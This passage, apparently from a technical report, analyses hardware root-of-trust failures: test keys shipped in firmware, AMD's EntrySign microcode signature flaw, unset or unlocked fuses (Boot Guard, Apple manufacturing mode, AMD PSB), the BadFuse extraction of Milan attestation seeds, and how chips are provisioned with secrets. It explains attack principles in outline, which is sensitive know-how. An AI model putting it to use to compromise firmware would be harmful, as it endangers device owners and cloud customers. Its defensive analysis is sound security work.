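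The same scan found that Lenovo used 154 different Platform Keys of its own in firmware from 2021 to 2024, and Acer used six. Matrosov and Pagani see advantages in both approaches. Six keys are easier to store, guard and keep track of than 154, but a leaked key affects more devices, all of which the manufacturer has to update.

AMI's test keys had the drawbacks of both using few keys and using many, because each one covered products from several companies and none of those companies could control who else had a copy. A small set of well-controlled keys seems defensible if the manufacturer can replace them. The case for using many keys is stronger when they are fused, because the manufacturer cannot repair the boards that a leak affects.

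### EntrySign: an example key in AMD processors

AMD's private signing key stayed secret, but a different mistake let Google's researchers make AMD processors accept microcode that AMD had not signed. They called the flaw EntrySign, and its main record is CVE-2024-56161.

Every AMD microcode patch comes with a signature and the public key that verifies it. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025), the processor checks that key by reducing it to a 128-bit value and comparing the result with a value burned into the processor at manufacture. Caliptra and Boot Guard do much the same with their fused hashes. The method is safe only if nobody can find a different public key that gives the same value.

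A cryptographic hash function provides that guarantee, but AMD used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code, which is a checksum calculated with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The receiver recalculates the checksum, and a match shows that the message came from someone who knows the key. CMAC is designed to protect only against people who do not have the key. According to Google's write-up, anyone with the key can follow the intermediate values of the calculation and adjust a different input until it gives the same final result. Solar Designer (2025) quotes the write-up at length in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a thread on the Openwall security mailing list.

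The processor's test was, in outline:

accept the public key if CMAC(K, public key) = burned-in value

Every processor must contain the checksum key, K, to calculate the checksum. Google found that K in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in NIST's CMAC publication, SP 800-38B, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. With K, the researchers created new public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's. AMD also used CMAC to hash the patch's contents for signing, and the researchers broke that step too.

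A reply in a thread archived by Openwall suggests that AMD's engineers chose a published key because they did not realise it had to be secret, so a standard, well-tested value seemed sensible. This is plausible, and on that reading the main mistake was using a function that relies on a secret key instead of a real hash function, which has no secret to extract. A random key would have delayed the attack but probably not prevented it. Google argued that an attacker could extract the key from a single chip, for example with an electron microscope, and use it to defeat every chip that shares it.

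### Which processors were affected, and the repair

Google's advisory of 3 February 2025, as reproduced by Solar Designer, covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, AMD's processor designs from 2017 onwards. AMD's bulletin listed the matching server processors, the EPYC 7001, 7002, 7003 and 9004 series, and AMD added Zen 5 to it on 7 April. Matrosov and Pagani note that AMD also issued a wider bulletin that included its Ryzen processors for PCs.

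To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine itself, outside any virtual machine. That is a considerable obstacle on a home PC but a much smaller one in cloud computing, where the company that runs the server already has those rights. AMD sells a feature called SEV-SNP to protect a customer's virtual machine from that company. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and acknowledged that malicious microcode could expose or alter the protected customer's data.

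Google's public demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, but marked the result as invalid so that correctly written software would ignore it. MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces a summary in which AMD said it knew of no real attacks.

AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function of its own design. The faulty check is in the processor's ROM, so the fix has to be in place before an attacker can try to load a patch. AMD's security processor, a separate core inside the chip, therefore updates the check before the main cores can load any microcode. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December.

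The repair requires a firmware update from each computer's manufacturer, and Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating-system update alone is not enough. The new patches use a new signature format that processors cannot verify without the firmware update. Machines without it are limited to AMD's last compatible microcode, from October 2025, so they also miss later microcode fixes for unrelated flaws.

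A customer renting a protected virtual machine can check whether the server has the fix by comparing the firmware and microcode version numbers in the attestation report with the minimum versions in AMD's bulletin. On some platforms, AMD had to update the SEV firmware to make this check possible.

### The dispute over Supermicro's test key

After PKfail, Binarly looked for test keys in the firmware of baseboard management controllers (BMCs), small computers on server motherboards that let administrators control the servers remotely. Binarly found a certificate named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST" in some Supermicro firmware. Its *Repeatable Failures* (2024) lists 28 affected products.

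When the controller starts, its ROM checks a first bootloader, which checks a second, which checks the operating system. At each stage, a signature passes if it matches any of several public keys. Binarly ran the firmware in an emulator and saw both bootloaders use the test key as one of these keys.

Binarly could not observe the ROM's check without a physical device. But some images had a first bootloader signed with the test key, so Binarly inferred that the key was probably in the one-time-programmable memory of at least some controllers. If so, an update could not remove the key.

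Supermicro rejected the finding. Its reply, which Binarly published in full, made two main arguments:

- The production key must verify the entire firmware image before the test key can verify any single part, so the test key cannot get a false image accepted.
- The test key is strong, meets NIST's standard and is under strict access control, whatever its name.

Binarly accepted that nobody could exploit the problem at the time, because the key was strong and its private half had not leaked. But it doubted that Supermicro guarded the test key as well as the production key. Probably only the production key had come from an HSM, and the test certificate was valid for almost 50 years, compared with 15 for the production certificate. Binarly said that the check of the entire image might exist, but that only the contents of the ROM and the one-time-programmable memory could prove it. Standard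 ROM code for this type of controller checks only the first bootloader.

Binarly's formal advisory, *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation*, was harsher than its article. It called the risk critical and described it as "quite possible" for an attacker to obtain the private key. The article's assessment is better supported, since no copy of the private key is known to have surfaced. A test or debug label also does not prove that a key or certificate is dangerous. Matrosov and Pagani found an Intel debug certificate in another firmware component, on devices released between 2019 and 2024, but concluded that it posed no security problem after comparing the code with the production version.

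Later events weakened Supermicro's first argument. A flaw that became public in January 2025 let attackers bypass the validation of Supermicro's BMC firmware. Binarly's researchers defeated the fix, then defeated Supermicro's new fixes too, as Ivanov (2026) recounts. If the validation they bypassed is the full-image check that Supermicro relied on, it was less dependable than the company claimed. Whether the ROM performs such a check is still an open question. In May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani found that the latest firmware for the affected products still contained the test key and that parts of the images were still signed with it.

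### Checks that would have caught the keys before shipment

A manufacturer could have caught PKfail by reading the Platform Key from the memory of a finished PC, comparing it with the key in its own HSM, and stopping the shipment if the two differed. This check is more reliable than searching for known test keys or warning words. The 2019 search for such words failed on compressed images. It would also have missed a Phoenix sample key that Pagani found in four uploads, because the text in its certificate is "Phoenix PK Example", with no warning. Reading the key from a running machine also avoids the false alarm that Dell's replacement module would cause in a search of firmware images.

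Buyers can make a weaker version of the same check. They usually do not know which Platform Key the manufacturer intended, but they can reject known test keys. NSA encourages organisations to test the Secure Boot configuration of new devices on delivery, according to ExecutiveGov.

Ordinary product testing would not have found EntrySign, because the processor accepted AMD's genuine patches and would have rejected randomly damaged ones. A search of the ROM for keys printed in standards documents would have found K, but AMD could then have replaced K with a random key and left the real defect in place. The missing check was a design review by a cryptographer, who would have asked what property the 128-bit comparison needs and whether CMAC has it. An outside reviewer would have needed AMD's description of how the processor checks patches, which Google's researchers had to work out by reverse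 engineering.

Supermicro could list every public key that each boot stage of its controllers accepts, including those in one-time-programmable memory, with each key's purpose and owner. It could then sign a harmless but altered image with the test key alone and try to start a production board with it. If the board rejected the image, Supermicro's first argument would hold for that board. Binarly could not run this test because it did not have the private key.

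## Fuse programming and chips that leave the factory unlocked

Fuses hold key hashes and secrets, along with the settings that determine whether a chip uses them. A factory can install every key correctly but ship a chip that ignores them because nobody programmed the setting that turns a check on. It can also turn the check on but forget to block later changes.

### How a fuse works

A fuse bit starts at 0, and programming turns it into a 1, according to Microchip's *3.7.1 Description*, part of a chip manual.

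To program a bit, firmware selects its address and triggers a short high-voltage pulse, which blows the fuse permanently. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) reverse-engineered the routine for AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The firmware checks that the bit is not already set, waits until the programming circuit is idle, triggers the pulse, and reads status bits to confirm that it worked.

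Once a fuse bit is set to 1, it cannot be changed back to 0. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* names this as the difference from flash memory. It suits a version counter or a revocation mask, where every change adds a 1. But about half of the bits in a key hash are 0, and anyone who can operate the programming circuit can still turn those into 1s. They cannot replace the hash with one of their choice, but they can ruin it, so the chip needs a separate write lock to prevent further changes.

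At power-up, the hardware copies many fuse values into ordinary registers, where other circuits read them, according to OpenTitan documentation in the repository of Open Se Cura, a Google open-source project. Most of the chip never reads the fuses directly, so if a fuse's value is copied this way, blowing it takes effect only after a restart. An attacker who can alter the registers can override these values without touching the fuses.

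A fused secret can be erased only by blowing the bits that are still 0. Some bits stay at 0 despite the pulse, so *Tidying Up*, an article about adding an erase function to a fuse controller, uses an adjustable threshold. At 90%, for example, the controller counts a secret as erased once more than 90% of its fuses have blown.

### Guarding against bad programming

Pulses can fail and fuses can degrade, so chips store extra bits alongside important values. An error-correcting code (ECC) calculates check bits from the data so that the chip can find and repair a few wrong bits. Shen and Qin found that Milan's format has 5 check bits for every 8 bits of data, so a 32-byte secret needs 20 more bytes. The reference fuse memory in CHIPS Alliance's *Vendor PK Hash Fuse Encoding Example* has 6 optional check bits for every 16 bits of data. A standard code of either size can correct one wrong bit in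 each group and detect two.

A checksum covers the whole value. Milan's format uses a 4-byte Fletcher-32. The processor stops in the boot ROM if it finds an error it cannot correct or if the checksum does not match. The checksum only guards against accidental errors, because anyone who knows the value can calculate it without a secret.

For single-bit settings, AMD's firmware burns the bit in three places and combines the copies when it reads them. If it combines them by majority vote, one failed fuse would not change the result.

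Check bits make a value harder to update. If firmware programs the same word twice, the new check bits merge with the old ones, and the result may match neither value. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* warns that this could leave the device useless. Where a value has to change in the field, the designers choose its bit patterns in advance. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the fuse controller describes how each key slot can move from blank to enabled and then to disabled without causing an ECC error.

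OpenTitan links write protection to an integrity check. After programming a group of fuses, the factory has the hardware calculate a digest, a short value computed from their contents, and stores it with them. After that, nobody can write to the group again, and the chip can check it periodically. A failed check triggers a fatal alert, according to OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces*. If the factory programs the values but omits the digest, the group has neither write protection nor the integrity check.

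### Life-cycle states

Factory engineers need access to a chip's internal circuits to test it, but an attacker could use the same access to read its secrets. Life-cycle states enable this access for testing and disable it before sale. The list below follows OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*; other manufacturers use different names for similar stages.

| State | Purpose | What is open |
|---|---|---|
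| Raw | Blank chip on a new wafer | Only the life-cycle controller, which accepts an unlock code |
| Test unlocked | Wafer and package tests, first fuse programming | Processor, debugging and test circuits |
| Test locked | Time between test stages | Only the life-cycle controller |
| Development | Writing and testing software | Processor and debugging |
| Production | Normal use | Processor, without debugging or test circuits |
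| Production end | Normal use, with no route to repair | The same as in production |
| Repair (RMA) | Analysis of returned chips | Processor, debugging, test circuits and direct access to flash memory |
| Scrap | End of life | Only the life-cycle controller's port |

Between test stages, the factory must disable the test and debug functions so that someone who steals a tray of chips cannot use those functions. In OpenTitan's *manuf testplan*, the factory programs an unlock code, called a token, into the chip and then moves the chip to the locked state. The factory needs this token to unlock the chip for the next test stage. Another token moves the chip permanently from testing to development or production. Before that step, the factory should program the final settings and lock the fuses that hold them.

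The repair state unlocks almost everything on the chip, so moving a production chip into it requires its own token, and the hardware first erases the owner's code and data. A manufacturer can rule out repair by choosing the production-end state, but its engineers can then no longer unlock a faulty chip to diagnose it.

The tokens are 128 bits long. To stop an attacker from guessing them, OpenTitan limits a chip to 24 state changes and attempts over its lifetime, according to the documentation hosted by Open Se Cura. The chip records each attempt in fuses before it checks the token, so cutting the power after a wrong guess does not restore the attempt. After any request, successful or not, the chip shuts down most of its functions until it restarts.

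If the fuses don't match any valid state, OpenTitan behaves like a scrapped chip. A serious mistake in programming the state therefore produces a dead chip, which the factory will notice. Many PC platforms instead start normally when the factory omits a security setting, and they pass every test a customer is likely to run.

### Boot Guard fuses left unset

Even when a processor's design includes a security feature, the feature protects a particular machine only if the factory has enabled it there and locked the setting. Intel Boot Guard, the PC firmware check described above, was an early example of the difference between what a processor supports and how the factory configures it.

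The security researcher Alexander Ermolov reconstructed how manufacturers configure Boot Guard in his conference talk *Safeguarding rootkits*. The settings are stored in fuses that only the Intel Management Engine (ME), a separate processor in the chipset, can read and program. The manufacturer puts the intended values in the firmware image, closes "manufacturing mode" and restarts the machine. The ME then writes the values to the fuses.

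Ermolov found machines on which the manufacturer had never closed manufacturing mode. Boot Guard was neither enabled nor disabled on them, and parts of the flash memory were still writable. He listed all Gigabyte systems, all MSI systems, 21 types of Lenovo notebook, four types of Lenovo server, and machines from a few companies he could not name. The claim about every Gigabyte and MSI system is probably an extrapolation, since his slides list only seven computers he examined in detail.

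An attacker with control of the operating system could alter the firmware, have the machine fuse the hash of his own key, and close manufacturing mode. Boot Guard would then check firmware against the attacker's key, so it would protect the altered firmware and reject the manufacturer's. This is worse than having no Boot Guard, because the owner could no longer remove the malicious firmware by rewriting the flash chip.

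Intel told Ermolov it advises manufacturers to close the mode at the end of production. Lenovo released fixes and changed its manufacturing process where necessary. Ermolov thought some manufacturers had left the mode open on purpose to make servicing easier, and told them to find another way. He advised owners to close the mode themselves with Boot Guard unconfigured. This permanently prevents the machine from using Boot Guard, but it stops an attacker from configuring it.

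Boot Guard can be enabled without stopping bad firmware. One of the standard profiles described in Ermolov's talk checks the firmware, records its hash in the TPM and continues booting even if the check fails. Boot Guard then helps only if someone later inspects the recorded hash.

At the 2017 Black Hat security conference, Alex Matrosov, later of Binarly, said that not all manufacturers enable the protections in their hardware (SecurityWeek, 2017). Two years later, in *Modern Secure Boot Attacks*, he gave commercial reasons for this. Locked values complicate the supply chain, and a flaw in something locked is expensive because no update can repair it. He added that a company can advertise a feature as locked in hardware if it locks a single bit. In an article for Binarly (2021), he wrote that he had demonstrated an attack on a Gigabyte machine with Boot Guard fully active but insecurely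 configured.

### Apple laptops in manufacturing mode

In 2018 the security company Positive Technologies reported that Apple had made the same mistake. Its researchers Maxim Goryachy and Mark Ermolov (not the Ermolov above) found Apple laptops still in Intel's manufacturing mode, a flaw tracked as CVE-2018-4251.

inks' *Intel ME Manufacturing Mode* (2018) quotes the researchers' description of the mode. Manufacturers use it to configure and test a finished machine, and it gives access to one-time settings, including Boot Guard's mode, policy and key hash. They should close it before sale. According to Goryachy, an attacker with administrator rights could use the open mode to install an old, vulnerable version of the ME's firmware and exploit that version to hide in the machine.

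The researchers also tested Lenovo Yoga and ThinkPad notebooks and found that the mode was closed on them, according to AppleInsider's *Apple left Intel processor management and testing tools unlocked for years*. That fits Lenovo's statement to Alexander Ermolov that it had changed its manufacturing process.

Apple called the flaw "a device configuration issue" and fixed it with a software update. Positive Technologies says the fix came in macOS 10.13.4, but AppleInsider and HITB's *Some Apple laptops shipped with Intel chips in "manufacturing mode"* both give 10.13.5, released in June 2018. An update could fix the flaw because manufacturing mode had been left open and Apple could still close it. The update could not have reversed any fuses that an attacker had already set.

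### AMD Platform Secure Boot left unconfigured

AMD's counterpart to Boot Guard is Platform Secure Boot (PSB). AMD ships its processors with PSB off. AMD told the server-review site ServeTheHome that a computer manufacturer can set fuses in the processor that bind it to the manufacturer's firmware signing key. A processor locked by one server manufacturer may not work in another's machine, which makes it harder to resell.

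For *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024), the security consultancy IOActive tested PCs from several manufacturers and found that almost none had PSB enabled. If the manufacturer builds the firmware with PSB support, the machine programs its fuses automatically the first time it starts. On the vulnerable machines, the firmware image lacked the manufacturer's signing key or the signature that PSB needs. Engineers therefore probably left these out when they built the firmware, before any machine reached the end of the production line.

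The unset fuses were also unlocked. IOActive noted that an attacker could lock them with PSB switched off, and the manufacturer could then never enable PSB on that machine.

The manufacturers' replies differed:

- Acer called PSB an optional feature and did not consider its absence a vulnerability, because Secure Boot and its protection of the flash chip were active.
- Lenovo said that PSB had been standard on its consumer laptops since 2022. It did not want to enable it on older machines already in use, in case something went wrong.
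- Huawei said that it had not enabled PSB on its early AMD products, had no plan to change them, and asked IOActive not to publish.

Lenovo's caution is reasonable, since a mistake in burning the fuses could leave a customer's laptop unable to start. Acer's argument is weaker, because PSB is meant to catch altered firmware after the flash protection fails, and IOActive's scenario starts with an attacker who has found a flaw in that protection.

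IOActive also examined one of the few machines with PSB enabled, a Lenovo ThinkPad P16s. AMD's hardware checks only the first part of the firmware, and code from the computer manufacturer has to check the rest. Lenovo's code didn't check one section, so the laptop ran a driver that IOActive inserted there. Lenovo has since published fixes for this flaw, CVE-2023-5078.

In 2026 Shen and Qin found that most motherboard manufacturers still leave PSB unconfigured, apart from a few that sell complete, customised machines. They gave no figures, and IOActive's list of machines was not a random sample, so the share of PCs with PSB unconfigured is uncertain.

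### Checking the settings on one machine

Owners can check some of these settings themselves with a free tool called Host Security ID. *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025), by the PC firmware developer 3mdeb, shows the tool's results for one computer, with separate lines for whether manufacturing mode is locked, whether debugging is disabled and whether Boot Guard is enabled.

Such a tool can contradict the machine's setup menu. In April 2026 a Linux user ran one on a PC with an AMD Ryzen 7 9700X processor. The menu showed memory encryption as enabled, but the tool reported it as unsupported, although it had worked under earlier firmware. Jacobs recounts in *AMD quietly disabled RAM encryption on some Ryzen CPUs* that the motherboard manufacturer MSI traced the change to a new version of AMD's start-up code. AMD had told MSI that it supports the feature only on its PRO processors. The chip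 apparently could still encrypt memory but was not doing so.

Host Security ID runs on the machine it examines, so a dishonest owner can falsify its results. A remote verifier therefore needs the settings in a signed attestation report and must trust that the signing key is still secret. In AMD's Milan processors, that secrecy depended on fuse settings customers could not see. AMD has published nothing on how it protects the secret at the root of these keys, so Shen and Qin had to work it out from the firmware and experiments.

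### AMD's version-bound attestation keys

Milan, sold as the EPYC 7003 series, was the first generation with SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for cloud customers' virtual machines. AMD's security processor signs SEV-SNP's attestation reports.

In AMD's earlier versions of the technology, each chip had one fixed attestation key. An attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, extract the key, and then sign reports that falsely listed the newest version. AMD replaced that key with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on both the chip and the firmware's security version number.

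The VCEK starts from a 32-byte root seed in the fuses, which is unique to the chip. The boot ROM hashes the seed repeatedly. With H as the hash function and version numbers from 0 to 255, the chain is:

seed₂₅₅ = root seed

seedₙ₋₁ = H(seedₙ)

Firmware version v receives a value derived from seedᵥ, which the boot ROM computes by applying the hash function H to the root seed 255 − v times. That is 249 times for version 6 and 250 for version 5. Version 6 firmware can therefore compute the version 5 seed with one more hash, but version 5 firmware would have to reverse H to get the version 6 seed, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

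Before the next stage starts, the boot ROM blocks access to the root seed and erases every seed above the current version. It then hashes seedᵥ once more, with a fixed block of zeros in front, so that the value it passes on cannot also be one of the seeds in the hash chain. The chip repeats the process for the later layers, so the final key depends on the version numbers of the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode.

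An attacker who breaks version 5 can therefore sign reports as version 5 or below, but not as the version 6 that a stricter customer might require. AMD kept the ability to calculate keys for older versions so that an updated machine can still produce attestations for them.

DICE, the scheme that Caliptra uses, mixes a hash of the firmware into the key, while AMD's scheme mixes in only the firmware's version number. Under AMD's scheme, two different firmware images with the same version number get the same key. AMD can therefore release several builds under one version number, but the key gives no evidence of which build is running.

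Every seed in the chain comes from the root seed, so anyone who obtains that seed can calculate the key for any version, including versions that AMD has not released. AMD therefore cannot lock an attacker out by raising the version number. The attacker's forged reports also pass the certificate check, because AMD's online service supplies a genuine certificate for each chip and version, and the attacker's key matches it.

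### BadFuse

Shen and Qin showed that their attack, BadFuse, could extract the root seed from Milan processors using software alone. The main defect is in how the chip protects its secret fuses.

AMD protected these fuses against reading. After the boot ROM loads the secrets, it sets a hardware latch that blocks further reads until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin tested the latch and got back only zeros.

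The latch does not cover the separate circuit that programs fuses. AMD's bootloader, which runs after the boot ROM, includes a programming routine so that computer manufacturers can set the PSB fuses. With the factory's default settings, code at this level could also write to the secret fuses. Shen and Qin could not determine whether the hardware lacks write protection for these fuses or has it switched off.

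They found two other settings that mattered:

- AMD had reserved fuses for ECC bits and a checksum on the root seed, but the fuses that switch these checks on were unset. The processor therefore accepted a seed that somebody had altered.
- The boot ROM supports an undocumented second key. It normally compares AMD's public key with a hash in the ROM, but if a certain group of fuses is not empty, it uses the hash in those fuses instead. The group was empty and writable, so whoever filled it could replace AMD as the authority over that chip's firmware.

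Shen and Qin obtained the root seed in two independent ways, one through the empty key slot and the other through write access to the seed itself. The second method shows that blocking reads is not enough to keep a value secret if an attacker can change it and observe how the chip behaves afterwards.

To use either method, an attacker must first run their own code on the security processor. Shen and Qin did this with MilanLaunchy, their exploit for a 2021 flaw in the boot ROM's handling of encrypted firmware. The attacker must control the server and be able to rewrite its flash chip, but doesn't have to open the case. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect even against a cloud company that can do both. Buhren and colleagues had attacked the same seed in 2021, but they needed physical access to disturb the processor's voltage.

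The researchers tested MilanLaunchy on EPYC 7413 processors and limited their claim to the Milan generation. Milan's successors, built on Zen 4 and Zen 5, check the firmware again after decrypting it, which blocks the method MilanLaunchy uses. This second check doesn't show whether the fuses in those processors are write-protected.

Extracting the root seed from a Milan chip also undermines the defence against the EntrySign microcode flaw. That defence relies on customers checking the version numbers in the attestation report, and an attacker who has the seed can put any version numbers he chooses in the report.

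### AMD's reply and the possible repairs

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied to the second report on 29 April. According to the reply, as Shen and Qin reproduce it, AMD's internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" because BadFuse needs MilanLaunchy first, which uses a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a security notice of 12 May, does not mention BadFuse. It describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is "not possible on modern firmware". The attack is not possible while a server runs modern firmware, but an attacker who controls the flash chip can reinstall the vulnerable bootloader, because the boot ROM cannot be changed and does not reject old versions.

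BadFuse does depend on an earlier flaw, as AMD says, but that is a poor reason to take no action. AMD designed version-bound keys to protect against attackers who go back to old firmware and break it. Its 2021 repair raised the version number, so an attacker who used the old flaw got keys only for the old version. Shen and Qin agree that this was effective on its own. BadFuse removes that limit, so a flaw that affected one old version now affects all versions. Any other flaw that gave an attacker as much control over a Milan security processor would have the same result.

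Shen and Qin propose several repairs:

- **Boot ROM:** remove support for a second root key, and audit the code more thoroughly.
- **Key derivation:** mix the public key that verified the firmware into the derivation, so that firmware signed with another key gets different seeds. Alternatively, use a hash of the firmware, as in DICE. AMD would then lose attestation for older versions and could not release several builds under one number.
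- **Fuse hardware:** add write protection for the root seed, or always enforce its ECC and checksum. Enforcement would stop the processor from starting with a heavily altered seed, and so limit how much an attacker could learn.

The first two repairs need a new boot ROM, so they can help only future processors. AMD would also find it hard to switch on the integrity checks in chips already sold, because the check bits have to match the seed and no firmware after the boot ROM is supposed to be able to read the seed. If Milan contains a write lock, new firmware could perhaps activate it, but an attacker could undo this by reinstalling the old firmware, unless the lock is itself a fuse. These obstacles may explain AMD's decision better than the reason it gave.

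The integrity checks would have been much easier to enable at the factory, where the equipment that programs the seed could have written its check bits and the enabling fuses in the same session. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes another 2026 attack on SEV-SNP, in which the relevant lock existed but AMD relied on the motherboard's firmware to set it. SEV-SNP treats that firmware as untrusted, so the attacker could leave the lock unset.

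## How a chip gets its secret identity

An attacker does not need a technique like BadFuse if somebody at the factory kept a copy of the chip's device secret, and nothing on the chip shows that the copy exists. How easy the secret is to copy depends on where it comes from. A machine outside the chip can generate it and write it in, or the chip can either generate it itself or derive it from tiny physical differences in its own silicon.

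### Injection from outside

In key injection, a factory computer (preferably an HSM) generates a random number, and the test equipment programs it into the chip's fuses. Caliptra 1.0 worked this way, and CHIPS Alliance still allows it in version 2.0. With key injection, the manufacturer can thoroughly test one good random number generator instead of relying on a small one in every chip.

The drawback is that the secret exists outside the chip. The machine that generates it, or any equipment that handles it unencrypted, can keep a copy in a database, log or backup. Caliptra reduces the risk from such equipment, because a tester that records the encoded value stored in the fuses does not yet have the device secret. But a whole class of chips shares the same decoding key, so anyone who obtains the key can decode every value recorded from that class. CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers to consider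 this threat and the threat of equipment that injects the same value into several chips.

OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a way to keep the test equipment from seeing the secret at all:

1. The chip generates a temporary key pair. It sends out the public key and its own identifier, with a message authentication code (MAC) that protects both from changes.
2. The tester passes these to a provisioning appliance, which is a local server with an HSM. The appliance checks the MAC.
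3. The appliance generates the device secrets and a certificate and encrypts them with a key that only this chip can work out.
4. The tester relays the ciphertext. The chip checks that it came from an approved appliance, decrypts it and stores the secrets in its fuses and flash memory.

OpenTitan does not trust the foundry, which makes the wafers, or the company that packages and tests the chips to keep secrets, and this scheme does not require them to. However, the appliance has held the secrets of every device, and no test of a finished chip can show whether the appliance erased them.

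Some industry guidance relies on the manufacturer's good conduct. *Appendix B* of Secure Device Onboard, a scheme for enrolling new devices, recommends generating the key inside the device. But it also permits a manufacturer with adequate security to generate the key elsewhere, program it into the device and then discard its own copy.

### Generation on the chip

If the chip generates its own secret, no other machine in the factory has to handle it. In the boot ROM specification for CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the ROM takes 512 bits from the chip's internal random number generator and writes them to the fuses. The factory starts the process and then reads a status bit that shows whether it succeeded.

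The secret is only as unpredictable as the generator that produces it. The ROM runs health tests on the generator. By default, one test fails if a wire from the generator repeats the same bit 41 times in a row, and another fails if a sample has far too many or too few 1s. These tests can catch a broken generator, but not one that somebody designed to be predictable. For example, a circuit that encrypts a counter with a fixed key produces output that looks random, but anyone who knows the key can recalculate every device secret.

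An open design lets outsiders look for such a circuit. Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra in August and September 2023, and anyone else can read the published circuit descriptions and ROM code. But a design review doesn't examine the finished silicon. The CHIPS Alliance specification also doesn't cover the integration of the foundry's components or analogue circuits, which often include a random number generator's noise source.

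Manufacturers' descriptions can leave unclear how a chip got its key. NXP states that each of its i.MX processors has a random 256-bit master key, fused during manufacture, that is unreadable and usable only by the chip's encryption hardware. That description would fit either a key the chip generated itself or one that came from a factory server with a backup.

### Derivation from physical variation

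A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on manufacturing variation that nobody can control. In one common type, memory cells settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the value each cell tends to take depends on slight mismatches between its transistors. The chip reads the pattern and turns it into a secret.

A few cells settle differently from one start to the next, but a cryptographic key has to be exact. In a typical design, the chip therefore takes a reference reading at the factory, a step called enrolment, and stores correction data known as helper data. With G as the function that calculates the helper data and C as the correction, the scheme in outline is:

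helper data = G(reference reading)

reference reading = C(new reading, helper data)

device secret = hash(reference reading)

The correction works as long as the new reading differs from the reference in only a few bits. The helper data reveal something about the reading, so the designer must show that an attacker who has them still cannot guess the rest.

With a physically unclonable function (PUF), nobody has to transport or store the secret, and there are no blown fuses to read under a microscope when the power is off. The circuit is called unclonable because nobody can build a second chip with the same pattern. But if the test equipment can read the pattern during enrolment, the factory can copy the secret as easily as an injected one. CHIPS Alliance mentions a PUF as a possible source of Caliptra's device secret.

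| Method | Who could copy the secret during manufacture | Record that remains | What an outsider can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Whoever runs the machine that generates it, or equipment that handles it unencrypted | Possibly the secret itself, in a database, log or backup | Whether two chips have the same public key, but not whether the factory deleted its copies |
| Generation on the chip | Someone who can predict the generator, or read the secret before the factory locks the chip | The public key and certificate request | Whether a published design gives the secret a way out, but not whether the silicon matches the design |
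| Physical variation | Someone who can read the raw pattern during enrolment | Helper data, the public key and the certificate request | Whether a published design exposes the pattern, but again not whether the silicon matches |

### Caliptra's provisioning flow

The manufacturer has to certify the chip's public key whichever method it uses. The steps below are for a Caliptra 2 chip that generates its own secret, and they follow CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide and ROM specification. Each step is listed with a failure that could go unnoticed.

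1. The tester, a machine connected to the chip's debug port, moves the blank chip into an unlocked test state and checks that its circuits work. The token for this move is a constant in the circuit design. Anyone who learns it can open other blank chips of that design, including stolen ones.
2. The tester programs the tokens that control later changes of life-cycle state, including the move into repair mode. A chip with predictable tokens works just as well as one with random tokens. OpenTitan's tokens reach each chip unencrypted, so its test equipment could also record them.
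3. The tester moves the chip into the manufacturing state and programs the hash of the firmware signing keys. If somebody has loaded the hash of a test key, the chip will still start and pass its tests with firmware signed by that key.
4. The tester requests a device secret. The ROM confirms that the chip is in the manufacturing state, writes the 512 random bits to the fuses, and locks that group of fuses. The status bit would report a failed write, but not a predictable number.
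5. The tester requests a certificate signing request. The ROM derives two identity key pairs from the device secret, one for elliptic-curve signatures and one for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. It puts each public key into a request, signs the request with the matching private key and adds a MAC. The requests also use a serial number from the fuses. If the tester programmed the wrong serial number, the request is cryptographically perfect but names another chip.
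6. The tester forwards the requests and the MAC to the HSM, which should be on an isolated manufacturing network. The HSM checks the MAC and signs the certificates. The MAC blocks the substitution of requests that was possible with version 1.0. But someone who has copied the MAC key can obtain certificates for keys they generated themselves, and the HSM's log will show ordinary requests.
7. The tester can store the certificates in the device's memory. If it mixes up two chips' certificates, nobody may notice until a verifier first checks one. OpenTitan catches this mistake at the factory by having the chip derive its identity key again and compare it with the certificate. The Caliptra guide's outline has no such comparison.
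8. The tester moves the chip into its production state, which closes the manufacturing functions. A chip that misses this step can still work normally for its owner, although its certificates show the wrong state.

A chip can also be stolen between steps 6 and 8. The factory should scrap any chip that gets its certificates and then fails a later test. If someone takes the chip home instead, they have a genuine chip with valid certificates and no shipping record. The manufacturer can detect this only by comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips shipped and destroyed.

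The MAC in step 6 depends on a secret key that the chip and the HSM already share before the chip has an identity. CHIPS Alliance lists this key among Caliptra 2's hardware features. If a manufacturer builds the same key into every chip, an attacker who extracts it from one could forge requests for any number of others. OpenTitan has a similar arrangement. Its document does not disclose the details of the authentication function, and it assumes that the foundry does not collude with the packaging and test company to attack that function.

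These published designs therefore do not describe how a particular factory works. CHIPS Alliance calls operational security during manufacturing critical but leaves it out of the specification. According to its guide, the reference firmware and tools for provisioning were still under development, so a manufacturer that could not wait had to write its own.

### The two root secrets in Intel SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a program inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. An SGX processor has two root secrets in its fuses, and Intel describes a different origin for each.

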